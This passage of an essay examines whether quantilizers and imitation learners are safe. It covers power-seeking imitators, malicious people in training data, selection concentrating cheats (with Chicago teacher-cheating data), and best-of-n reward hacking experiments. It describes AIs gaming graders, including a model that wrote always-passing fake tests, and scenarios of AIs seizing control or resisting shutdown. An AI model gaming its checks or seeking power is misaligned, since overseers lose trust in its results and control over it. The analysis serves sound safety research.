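Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could survive training. To imitate people, the network needs a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that prediction every time, which they remark a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent can't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve the prediction, and that gives it very little control over how training adjusts a large number of parameters.

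The argument about survival is more persuasive while the network still makes mistakes, because training can then put its parameters to better use. Once the network imitates people almost perfectly, the training adjustments average out to nearly zero for every parameter, including the subagent's. Only random drift or a general pressure towards simplicity would then remove the subagent. Cohen and Hutter say the argument isn't conclusive, partly because networks that reuse the same parameters for several purposes complicate it.

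Their conclusion also covers fewer systems than it might seem to. They contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, and they consider such agents a serious danger. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. Even if the predictive model is safe, a reinforcement learner kept close to it may not be, and nor may a quantilizer.

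### There is no record of people with overwhelming power

Even a flawless imitator is only as safe as the people it imitates. Matthew Barnett raised this problem in the forum discussion of Grilo's 2024 post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which shared an earlier version of Cohen and Hutter's paper. He argued that nobody has ever taken total control over humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly acquired that power. We can therefore infer very little about people's wishes from the fact that nobody has taken control so far.

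If Barnett is right, the imitator's resemblance to people can't settle whether it would seize control. An AI that could easily overpower everyone would be in a situation no human has faced. No person has ever taken over the world, or been able to and chosen not to, so we can't tell from history which would be the better imitation. Plenty of people seek wealth and power, but they usually stop short of ruling everyone. They may stop because they have enough, or because other people stop them.

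Barnett agrees that imitation learning is probably safe, but mainly because imitators are unlikely to become powerful enough to take over. Many other designs could achieve the same kind of safety by limiting what an AI can do, and Barnett thinks it is unsound to rely on this in the long run. Keeping a quantilizer weak also conflicts with its purpose, which is to do better than people.

Vasco Grilo, who had shared the paper, replied that people's wish for more power tends to run out. Someone who receives $10 million will probably invest it sensibly rather than take enormous risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and a good imitator would have the same disposition. People also usually gain power gradually, so an AI that gained it suddenly would be a poor imitation.

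Barnett accepted that imitators would probably avoid large gambles, but thought that many people would take the $10 trillion if they could get it without consequences, even without broad consent. He would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would do so. That figure is a guess, but if it is right, an imitator drawn from the whole population would take the money at least 10% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an action up to ten times as likely, so it could take the money every time.

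Grilo also argued that there would be many imitators and that none would become nearly all-powerful overnight. New technologies usually spread through the economy, so we should be sceptical that one AI would gain control over all the others and all humans. Imitators would then check one another, much as people and institutions do now. Barnett agreed that this was likely, but thought it supported the view that imitators are safe because they lack power.

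Ordinary harmlessness is still a useful kind of safety if it lasts. Society has never relied on everyone having good motives, and there is no obvious reason to demand more of machines that behave like people. But more imitators mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each of 1,000 imitators independently has a 0.1% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. The others must be able to stop it, which depends on whether defence is easier than attack. They must also be willing to stop it, and quantilizers that all pursue the same score may have less reason than people do to oppose one another.

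### Some people want to do harm

An imitator of people in general also imitates the worst of them. In the comments on Grilo's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called the case for imitation naive because some individuals and groups want mass death, or even human extinction. His examples included violent religious extremists and radical environmentalists who call for a much smaller population.

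Grilo answered that such groups won't be able to afford the most powerful models, citing a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini. Grilo also expects these groups to control a shrinking share of the world's resources, and thinks this share matters more than the absolute amount. Many people who say they would like fewer humans would also refuse to kill anyone.

These are reasonable points about who will build the leading systems, although a group that can't afford to train a model may still get a copy of one. They are less reassuring about what a model learns, because malicious people can appear in an imitator's training data even if nobody builds it for malicious purposes. If the base distribution represents everyone, it includes malicious people in proportion to their numbers, or to how much of the data they produced.

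David Althaus, who studies how human malice could shape the long-term future, worries about two overlapping types of people. Those with malevolent traits, such as psychopathy, sadism or spitefulness, may enjoy hurting others. Fanatics treat their ideology as beyond question, see those who disagree as evil, and may regard cruelty towards them as a duty. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Survey answers like these show little about what those people would do, but they suggest that a wish for extreme punishment isn't confined to a few tyrants.

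Althaus mainly worries that these values may survive reflection. Ordinary selfishness or confusion might fade if people had more time, knowledge and resources. But fanatical ideologies forbid the doubts that would change them, and some malevolent people see empathy as weakness. This is a problem for Byrnes's "even better alignment" as well as for imitation, because an AI that pursued such a person's considered preferences could be worse than one that only copied their daily routine. Other people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could. Restraint may be all that keeps these people harmless, so it matters whether an imitator learns the restraint along with the urges.

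Cohen and Hutter's phrase "very few humans" therefore needs a number. Suppose that 10% of people would take total control if they could, and that 1% of those would then accept extinction. An imitator of people in general would do both one time in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do both up to 100 times as often, or one time in 10. That limit would fall to one in 1,000 only if no more than one person in 100,000 were willing to do both. Nobody knows the human rate, and how close the quantilizer comes to the limit also depends on how its score ranks such people.

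Imitating a few carefully chosen people would exclude most malevolent people, but it wouldn't provide any record of how the chosen people behave with overwhelming power.

### The safe version may not be useful enough

Designers could avoid much of this trouble by keeping the imitator close to ordinary human abilities. Cole Wyeth argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that such an imitator would still be valuable. A faithful simulation of a trustworthy researcher could run faster as computers improved, and people would have good reason to trust its work on making other AIs safe.

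Byrnes objects that an imitator of this kind would lack the crucial human ability to keep learning. Over months or years, people can go from confusion about a subject to expertise, inventing new concepts along the way. A model trained once to reproduce human behaviour can learn things within a conversation, but Byrnes doubts that it can keep doing so indefinitely.

In a debate with Wyeth, Byrnes illustrated the objection with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose someone stops its training at a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and trains a second network to imitate its whole course of improvement up to that point. Byrnes felt strongly that the second network couldn't, with no further training, continue that improvement until it played at 3500, far beyond any human. Imitating a player at one stage of its development is easy compared with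 imitating whatever makes it improve.

Another participant replied that a language model could in principle write out chess or Go positions, explore possible moves, and revise its own evaluations, all in one long text. Wyeth thought that future imitators could reproduce the improvement if they had a comparable amount of practice. In both replies, the system must do much more than repeat the behaviour in its training data, though Wyeth would still train it only to imitate people, including how they learn.

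The obvious alternative is to start with an imitator and add some other method of learning. Byrnes's example is a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If designers then train it to increase its score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts, and Cohen and Hutter's argument about imitators will no longer apply to it.

Byrnes had made a related objection to Kosoy's design. To help someone who is about to write down a new idea, the AI has to predict where the idea will lead better than the person can, so it may need to have had the idea already. Byrnes compared forming new concepts to playing a video game, because a learner has to try many moves and find out later which ones worked. An AI helping to invent microscopes might notice that a branch of mathematics could be relevant to lenses and make studying it a temporary goal. It would have to plan, set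 itself further goals, and learn which of its own thoughts were productive. Byrnes considered this kind of learning necessary, but also dangerous because an AI pursuing such goals might conclude that it should keep people from switching it off. Kosoy agreed that it was necessary and was already trying to describe it mathematically, but didn't think the objection invalidated the whole approach.

A quantilizer can get somewhat better results from an imitator without this kind of learning. If one researcher in 100 would think of a good approach to a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could find it every time, provided that its score ranked good approaches above the rest. But a concept that hardly anyone would think of has almost no probability under γ, and a quantilizer would find it only if q were too small to protect anyone.

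## When the highest scorers are cheats

Selecting for rare good ideas can also select for rare frauds. If one researcher in 100 would fake the results, and faked results look better than real ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can fake its results every time. This is the "evil humans" problem, although most of the humans it describes only cheat, meaning they get a high score in a way the designers didn't want.

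### How selection concentrates cheats

Suppose that a share p of people cheat at a task and that each person contributes one action to the base distribution. Among the top q of those actions, the cheats' share is

p × P(top q, given cheating) / q

where P(top q, given cheating) is the chance that a cheat scores high enough to be in the top q. For example, take 1,000 people of whom 10 cheat. The top tenth has 100 places, and if eight of the cheats get one, the quantilizer will cheat 8% of the time.

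Since a probability can't exceed 1, the share is at most p/q. It reaches that limit when every cheat outscores every honest person and there are enough places for all the cheats. The panic in the trading example reached it because that plan ranked first. By the same formula, selection removes cheats if they tend to score badly and favours kind people if they tend to score well.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a version of the same bound for an agent that picks at random among high-reward states. Its chance of picking a state with a false reward is at most the number of such states divided by the number it picks from. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards and high rewards are reasonably common, the best reward threshold keeps at least about the top 3% of states. The agent then falls short of the best possible reward by at most about 0.06 on a scale from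 0 to 1. If there are enough states with false rewards to fill the top group, the bound guarantees nothing.

In most jobs, some cheats do badly and some honest people do brilliantly. Suppose that honest people's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one person in 100 cheats. Cheating adds three points, so the cheats' scores have a mean of 3 and the same spread.

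| q | Score needed | Honest people who reach it | Cheats who reach it | Cheats' share of the top q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 9.1% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 4.29 | 0.0009% | 10% | 99% |

We can check the middle row with a population of a million people, 990,000 of them honest. About 3,700 honest people and 6,300 cheats score above 2.67, and these 10,000 people are the top 1%. At q = 0.001, only the top 1,000 remain, and about nine of them are honest.

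The share climbs so steeply because the scores are normally distributed. At a score of s, a given cheat is e^(3s − 4.5) times as likely as a given honest person to have that score, so each extra point multiplies the odds of cheating by about 20. Someone who scores 3 is roughly as likely to be a cheat as not, and someone who scores 4 has about a 95% chance of being one. The share also depends heavily on how many points cheating adds. If it added only one, cheats would make up 3.8% of the top tenth, 8.7% of the top hundredth and 16% of the top thousandth.

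This result is consistent with Taylor's theorem. At q = 0.001, the theorem's upper limit on cheating is 1,000 times the human rate of 1%, or 1,000%, so the actual rate of 99% is well within it. A limit of 100% or more gives no protection, and in this example the limit reaches 100% once q falls to 0.01. To guarantee that cheating stays below 2% regardless of how highly it scores, designers would have to set q above 0.5, and so keep more than half of everything people do.

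Designers may also get no warning that q is too low. Demski and Garrabrant describe the selection fraction as a knob that seems to improve performance as designers turn it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Here the quantilizer's average score rises from 1.92 at q = 0.1 to 3.37 at q = 0.01 and 4.76 at q = 0.001, so designers who watched only the score would see steady progress.

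Staying close to the base distribution protects against errors far from it, but a common form of cheating is close to it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a small example, using a generator whose average true reward is 0.3085. With one of the example's two proxy scores, best-of-n sampling lowers the true reward below this average because it increasingly favours a single bad output. A bounded form of conditioning, which limits how far the generator can shift, raises the proxy reward to 0.870 but lowers the true reward to about 0.042.

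### How good people can hide bad ones

Cheats are harder to notice in a population where most people do more good than the score records. Suppose 99% of acts have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. The average hidden effect is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

A hypothetical firm has 100 sales agents. Ninety-nine spend unpaid hours sorting out customers' problems, and each does one unit of good. The hundredth sells pensioners insurance they don't need and does 99 units of harm. The sales force is therefore harmless on balance, but the sales figures leave out both the help and the harm. The hundredth agent has the best figures, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 copies that agent every time and does 99 units of harm. With q = 0.1, it copies the harmful agent one time in ten and a helpful one otherwise, for an average of 9 units of harm.

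The loss of 99 is the largest that Carey's guarantee allows at q = 0.01 when people's hidden effects average zero and no hidden benefit exceeds 1.

This is why the inheritance argument needs the premise that hidden costs are one-sided. Designers could avoid the mistake by counting only the harm people do, without subtracting the good. Harm counted this way is never negative, so the original theorem applies. The average harm is 0.99, and dividing it by 0.01 correctly shows that the loss could be as high as 99.

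Most of the evidence that people are harmless is about the net effect of many people acting together. Hospitals and markets work tolerably well after conscientious people have made up for the others. A hospital where nurses quietly correct a reckless surgeon's mistakes may have good results, but a quantilizer that copies the surgeon will not necessarily have those nurses to correct its mistakes.

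### Bad people and bad acts

A cheating rate of 1% could mean that one person in 100 always cheats, or that everyone cheats on one task in 100. For a single task, the base distribution is the same in both cases, so a quantilizer can't behave differently. The cases differ when it selects behaviour spanning several tasks.

Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, scored as before, and the quantilizer draws a complete record of the job from the top 1% by total score. If one person in 100 always cheats, the cheats lead by about 300 points, while honest totals typically vary by about 10. The top 1% of records then all belong to cheats, and the quantilizer cheats on every task. If instead everyone cheats occasionally, the average record contains one act of cheating and the records in the top 1% contain about two. Each act adds only about three points to a total that typically varies by about 10, so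 records reach the top 1% mostly through good work.

Imitating one decent person who has occasional lapses is therefore safer than imitating a crowd that includes a few crooks, even if the overall rate of cheating is the same. But this advantage depends on choosing whole records. An agent that quantilized each task separately, again with q = 0.01, would cheat on 63% of them in both cases, even though the decent person rarely cheats.

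Finding the decent person may also be difficult. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers asking a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task. The model might instead describe someone who wrongly thinks they are good, which fits the request just as well. The post also says that harder selection might find an able biologist having the best insight of their life, who is still an ordinary person on a good day, but it might instead find a more capable biologist of a kind unlikely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. All three might score equally well.

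How much damage the agent does also depends on what other effects the cheating has. In the normal-distribution example, suppose that the three extra points are fake and that cheats are otherwise as able as everyone else. The table gives the quantilizer's average score, followed by its real performance, first if cheating is merely useless and then if each act of cheating also does five points of harm to other people.

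| q | Average score | Real performance if cheating is useless | Real performance if cheating also costs others 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 3.37 | 1.49 | −1.65 |
| 0.001 | 4.76 | 1.78 | −3.17 |

Useless cheating mainly reduces the benefit of selecting high scorers. At q = 0.001 the agent cheats almost every time, but it still performs well above the human average because the cheats who reach the top thousandth are also unusually able. Without any cheats, the same selection would give a real performance of 3.37, so the designers lose about half of what they hoped to gain, but nobody else is hurt. In the last column, the agent is worth having at q = 0.1 but does more harm than good at q = 0.01.

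Cheating may also be a sign of wider bad intent. Someone who pads a test score may do nothing worse, but someone who would ruin strangers to win a bonus might do other things that no one has thought to measure. Suppose that one cheat in 100, or one person in 10,000, would do serious harm given the chance, and that these people score about as well as other cheats. The quantilizer then copies such a person 0.6% of the time at q = 0.01 and 1% of the time at q = 0.001. The figure can't rise much further, because only 1% of cheats are dangerous. But if less scrupulous people also score higher, as might be true of the malevolent people Althaus worries about, the dangerous cheats will outrank the petty ones, and their share will keep rising as q falls.

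### How often people cheat when scores matter

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who changed pupils' answers or supplied the right ones on a multiple-choice test that Chicago's elementary schools gave every year. Their data included every answer from pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

Jacob and Levitt used two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, since the pupils hadn't learned the material. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving an identical run of answers, or pupils getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. In honest classes the two signs are largely unrelated, so they estimated how many classes would show both by chance and attributed the excess to cheating.

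By this method, at least 4% to 5% of classes cheated on one or more of the four tests each year, and between 1.1% and 2.1% cheated on any particular test. The true rates were probably higher. Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, and it caught the change less than 60% of the time. They also didn't count teachers who filled in blank answers at random, which seemed quite common.

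Their estimates also show how selection concentrates cheats in a real population. They ranked classes by how sharply scores rose and then fell back. About 2.1% of all classes both cheated on a given test and ranked in the top fifth, so roughly 10% of the top fifth were cheats. The same calculation gives 21% for the top tenth and 36% for the top twentieth. A ranking by test scores alone would probably concentrate cheats less, because this one was designed to catch them and ranks a class higher if its scores later fell.

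However, you can't always tell a cheat from an excellent teacher by their classes' scores. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) report an experiment in which the city retested about 120 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. On the original mathematics test, the classes they most suspected had gained 30.0 points since the previous year, compared with 16.9 for the city as a whole. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, which suggested good teaching, had gained an average of 28.8 points. On the retest, the suspected classes' gain fell to 19.3 points and the other group's fell to 25.5. In reading, the suspected classes' gain fell from 28.8 points to 12.6, while the other group kept all of its gain.

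Other cheats did not come near the top. Some classes with very suspicious answers had only ordinary gains, of 16.6 points in reading and 17.3 in mathematics, which fell to 7.8 and 6.8 on the retest. This fits Jacob and Levitt's guess that some bad teachers were cheating to hide how little their pupils had learned. A quantilizer that ranked teachers by their pupils' gains would seldom copy these teachers, so the danger depends on how many cheats are competent enough to reach the top.

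The Chicago data also suggest that cheating is concentrated in a minority. A class that had cheated on one other subject was about ten times as likely to have cheated on a given test as a class that had cheated on none, and a class that had cheated on all three other subjects was about 50 times as likely. Cheating also tended to recur in the same classroom the following year. For an agent that selects whole records, concentrated cheating is worse than cheating spread thinly across everyone. However, the data identify classrooms, not individual teachers, and they don't show whether people who alter answer sheets are dishonest in other ways.

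The rate of cheating can also rise with the stakes. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national standard in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils who failed the tests. Jacob and Levitt estimate that in classes one standard deviation below average, the first policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the second by about 0.65. These are large increases on an average rate of 1.1%. Stronger classes showed no significant change. Designers who estimate p from low-stakes records and use the estimate where the stakes are high may therefore choose a q that is much too low.

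In a forum discussion of when quantilization works, one participant argued that a cut-off might make people more honest. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' scores, every teacher gains by teaching to the test. If teachers only have to pass a threshold, good teachers who care about real learning can be fairly confident of passing honestly, and only bad teachers need to game the test. Chicago's probation rule set such a threshold, and cheating rose in weak classes but not in strong ones, as the argument predicts.

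But a school can set its threshold where most competent teachers will pass. A quantilizer's threshold is at the top tenth or hundredth, which most honest people can't reach, so people who wanted to pass would have more reason to cheat. Another participant replied that quantilizing is more like picking a teacher for a new classroom at random from those above some threshold. This works best if only a limited amount of the existing teachers' performance is faked. If the teachers respond to how the school selects them, they may all exploit the measure as far as they can, and there is no argument yet that anything would limit this.

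### Whether human cheating is harmful enough to matter

Defenders of quantilizers can accept all this and reply that human cheating usually does limited harm, while a maximiser would find something worse. The Chicago case supports the claim about human cheating. According to the Chicago Reporter, Levitt and Jacob found that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the rise in test scores between 1993 and 1999 and had no appreciable effect on the citywide results.

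The second half has some support too. In all three of Carey's simulated tasks, the agent trained to maximise the proxy score gamed it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports simple simulations in which an ordinary learning agent got stuck on a tile with a false reward and a quantilizing agent did better. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argued that this is the right comparison, since quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from a model of human behaviour, when the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. But the commenter thought an unsafe base distribution was a more important danger than the loss of safety from selection itself.

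The reply works if the worst thing any human cheat would do is tolerable even when the agent does it every time. A quantilizer with an accurate model of people never cheats in a way that no person would try. If no human cheat would cause more than L in harm, the agent's expected harm is at most L, however small q is. A maximiser has no such limit. The harm might be tolerable if, for instance, the agent taught a single class and altered its pupils' answers every year. The pupils would learn less than their scores suggested, but a retest would reveal the problem within weeks.

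The limit L can change, though, when an agent takes over the job. Jacob and Levitt estimated that there were roughly 200 cheating classes a year, in a city where about 100,000 pupils took the test. They knew of only one case in ten years in which the city had disciplined anyone for cheating. The harm therefore probably stayed small because each teacher handled only one class's answer sheets, rather than because teachers feared punishment. An agent that handled the answer sheets for a whole city could do far more damage.

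Each act of cheating can also become more harmful as cheating becomes more common. Chicago's test results were still useful because most classes were honest. If copies of one quantilizer ran the test in every classroom and cheated in 63% of them, the results would be nearly useless for identifying which schools needed help. The 1/q limit assumes that the harm of an act stays the same however often the agent performs it, so the harm measured when cheating is rare may not predict the harm when it is common.

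Even where the reply works, it shows only that a quantilizer is better than a maximiser. Designers can also reduce cheating by choosing a larger q. In the normal-distribution example with useless cheating, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises real performance only from 1.64 to 1.78, while the agent goes from cheating about one time in ten to almost every time. But a larger q doesn't help if the designers need a result that only cheats have achieved. If no honest teacher has ever raised a class by three grades in a year, an agent that has to do so will find only cheats to copy. Filtering out the cheats would leave nobody who had reached the target, so the designers would have to lower it or look for help outside the human distribution.

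## Experiments with human demonstrations and language models

Researchers have tested quantilizers in games and simulations, and developers use a similar method with language models. The tests bear on two questions the theory leaves open: whether a real agent that copies top-scoring people behaves as the mathematics predicts, and how fast quality falls when the score is a poor guide.

### Three games with human players

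Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three video games. Each game had a proxy score, which the agents received, and a true reward, which was used only to judge the results.

| Game | Recordings | Proxy score | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Minus one point per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
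| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball |

In Mountain Car, a car has to get from the valley between two hills to a finish line on the right-hand hill. Crossing the line ends the game, so an agent that earns points for being far to the right scores more by waiting just short of it. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward. Rewarding it for leaning forward is reasonable, and among the human players, leaning forward did correlate with good performance. In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudge the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely. Carey assumed that the designers wanted a high score without this trick.

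The experimenter played all the Mountain Car games. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper games in about four hours. Their separate counts add up to 3,735, not 3,835. The pinball games came from an existing collection of Atari games played by people.

The imitators learned by behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a player's next move from the current state of the game. Carey built the quantilizers by training the same kind of network on only the top fraction q of the recordings. The text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds. The maximisers were standard reinforcement learning algorithms, a different one for each game, and learned from the proxy score alone.

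The quantilizers did better than the maximisers, all three of which gamed their scores, but only one quantilizer clearly beat the imitator, in Hopper at q = 0.01. With larger values of q, the Hopper quantilizers did about as well as the imitator, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed only maximisation and not, on the whole, imitation.

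The best result came from Hopper, although Carey's theorems favour quantilizing only in pinball, where the hidden reward can't rise above zero. Carey points to two sources of error. The quantilizer had only a sample of what people do, and the network only approximated the recordings it learned from. Both errors were probably worst in pinball, where the top 1% of the recordings is about four games, compared with 38 in Hopper. In Hopper and Mountain Car the proxy score rose as q fell, as expected. In pinball it showed no clear trend, so training on higher-scoring games didn't reliably produce higher-scoring agents, and the selection that the theorem describes was weak.

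The guarantee is also only a lower bound on performance, so even an exact quantilizer could do worse than imitation. There was no such bound in the Hopper experiment, but forward lean predicted performance well over the range of things people did and very badly over the range open to a maximiser. Quantilizers are meant for that situation, and the Hopper result owes more to the choice of proxy than to the theorem.

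People can use the bumper trick too, which exposes a weakness in the idea that demonstrations supply whatever the designers forgot to write down. Someone playing for a high score has no reason to avoid the trick, since it breaks no rule of the game and the objection to it came later, from Carey. People's restraint can appear in the recordings only if they know what they are supposed to avoid. Carey gives no figure for how often the recorded players used the trick, so we can't tell how far selection concentrated it.

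### Choosing among places instead of people

The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* picks at random among high-reward states without imitating people, so its results show what random selection achieves without a human model. Its shortfall is at most 1 − (1 − √f)², where f is the share of states with false rewards. When f is 4%, as in the paper's simulations, the bound is 0.36.

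The simulations used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1, so high rewards were much rarer than the bound requires. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the reward an agent would earn by picking a tile above the threshold uniformly at random and staying on it.

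| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner | Learner with randomised moves | Quantilizing agent, at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.77 | 0.72 |

The ordinary learner got stuck on the false tile, and randomising its moves hardly helped, because the moves still favoured that tile. The quantilizing agent randomised its destination instead, and with two or four goal tiles it did about as well as choosing evenly would. With one goal tile, the same two tiles pass all three thresholds, so the results should all be near 0.45. They are lower, and the agent's definition doesn't explain why.

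These averages hide how widely outcomes vary, since an agent that settles on one tile gets either nearly all the reward or none. Even with four goal tiles, a uniformly random choice lands on the false one a fifth of the time. That risk is tolerable if the false reward is merely worthless, but much less so if it marks a disaster.

The paper also describes a more general agent, for worlds where it can't stay in one place and must choose among whole strategies. Choosing at random among high-scoring strategies may fail here, because many different strategies can draw their reward from the same false source. The general agent therefore has to choose among strategies that earn their reward in different states. The same problem could affect a distribution of human behaviour. Even if a hundred pinball players all have different styles, picking one of the top scorers at random gives no protection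 if they all got their scores by trapping the ball in the same corner. The boat race looks more promising, because circling for bonuses scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that gives up that 20% could probably choose among many winning routes.

### What happens to quality as n grows

A language model can write too many different answers to list and rank them all. The closest practical approximation to a quantilizer is best-of-n sampling, in which n replaces 1/q as the cap.

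*From Curiosity to Caution* gives some of the clearest measurements of how selecting from many sampled answers can go wrong. The experimenters drew up to 512 answers to each question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used a reward model to choose among them. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per question. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on a harder set of mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a varied set of difficult reasoning questions.

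The reward model's errors are easy to recognise. For one question, it ranked a long worked solution with incorrect arithmetic first out of 1,000 answers. For another, it ranked a short, correct answer in the required format 976th. On the difficult reasoning questions, the experimenters got much better results by ignoring the reward model's scores and choosing the answer that looked most like the language model's ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. This method chose a correct answer 22.1% of the time at n = 512.

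A better reward model gives different results. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, selected from 8,192 answers, which has the same cap as a quantilizer with q of about 0.0001. The table shows how much this selection changed the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-Mini, compared with a single draw.

| Reward model | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry questions | Advanced mathematics |
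|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The differences in the middle column are uncertain by about six points either way, but the pattern is clear. With the weakest reward model, extreme selection was worse than no selection on school mathematics. With the other reward models it helped, often a great deal, so performance doesn't have to decline at every value of n that a developer might use.

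Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can fully make up for a poor reward model. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of a good strategy by at least ¼ε√C, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers and C measures how much more often that strategy gives its favoured answers than the language model does. If good answers are 1% of what the language model writes, C is about 100, and with an error of 0.1 the shortfall can be a quarter of the whole reward scale. The rarer good answers are, the more accurate the reward model has to be, whether the method is a quantilizer or best-of-n.

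In the earlier example of cheats, the cheats scored three points higher than honest people on average. That turns out to be unnecessary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). As n grows, the spread comes to matter more than the average. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

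n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)² )

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger spread. With enough draws, a larger spread can let the top-scoring wrong answer catch up with the top-scoring right one. Suppose right answers average one point more than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers then catch up at around 3,000 draws if their standard deviation is 1.25, and at around seven if it is 1.5.

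A quantilizer has the same problem. If half of all answers are wrong and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, wrong answers make up 38% of the top tenth, 59% of the top hundredth and 83% of the top thousandth. Mild selection reduces the share of wrong answers, but harder selection raises it above half. Finding that cheats do worse than honest people on average therefore doesn't show that they do worse at the top.

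Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it can fail if true quality changes direction more than once between the lowest-scoring answers and the highest. In the earlier example of useless cheating, true quality changes direction twice, and real performance is about 1.7 at n = 30, 1.5 at n = 300 and 1.6 at n = 1,000. So a developer can't decide when to stop raising n just from whether quality is rising or falling, because either trend may reverse.

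Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by comparing proxy scores with a sample of true scores, which is practical if a slower or more expensive judge is available for a one-off check. Yano and colleagues try to do without true scores. They fit two bell curves to the proxy scores, treat the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and stop drawing once the top-scoring answer looks likely to come from the other curve. On problems where hacking occurred, this raised accuracy and needed fewer draws. But the method depends on correct answers having the higher average, so with human demonstrations it would mistake a group of successful cheaters for the people to imitate.

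Another remedy is to stop tying the strength of selection to the number of draws. Huang and colleagues weight each answer by how far its reward exceeds a cut-off, and a separate setting limits how much more common any answer can become, however many draws the system makes. With the weakest reward model, this turned the 5.6% loss on school mathematics into a gain of 0.9%, which is about the size of the margin of error. Extra draws also don't strengthen selection in a true quantilizer. They give it a more precise estimate of where the top tenth begins, but it still selects from the top tenth. The collapses at large n are therefore evidence against very small values of q, not against quantilizing as such.

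These experiments also measure quality rather than harm. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is useless but hurts nobody, so the experiments resemble the case of useless cheating. They don't test whether people's rate of serious harm is low enough to remain acceptable when a quantilizer multiplies it. The base distributions aren't purely human either, since models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained further after learning from human text.

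### Whether learning to cheat spreads

A quantilizer that copies people who pad their test scores may do little damage, unless such people also do worse things. Researchers can study a related question in language models by teaching a model one kind of cheating and checking whether its other behaviour changes.

Models readily learn to exploit flaws in a grader once training rewards it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to write programs through reinforcement learning and could fool the grader by supplying its own version of the test function that always passed. After the model discovered this exploit, 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt combined a wrong solution with a fake test.

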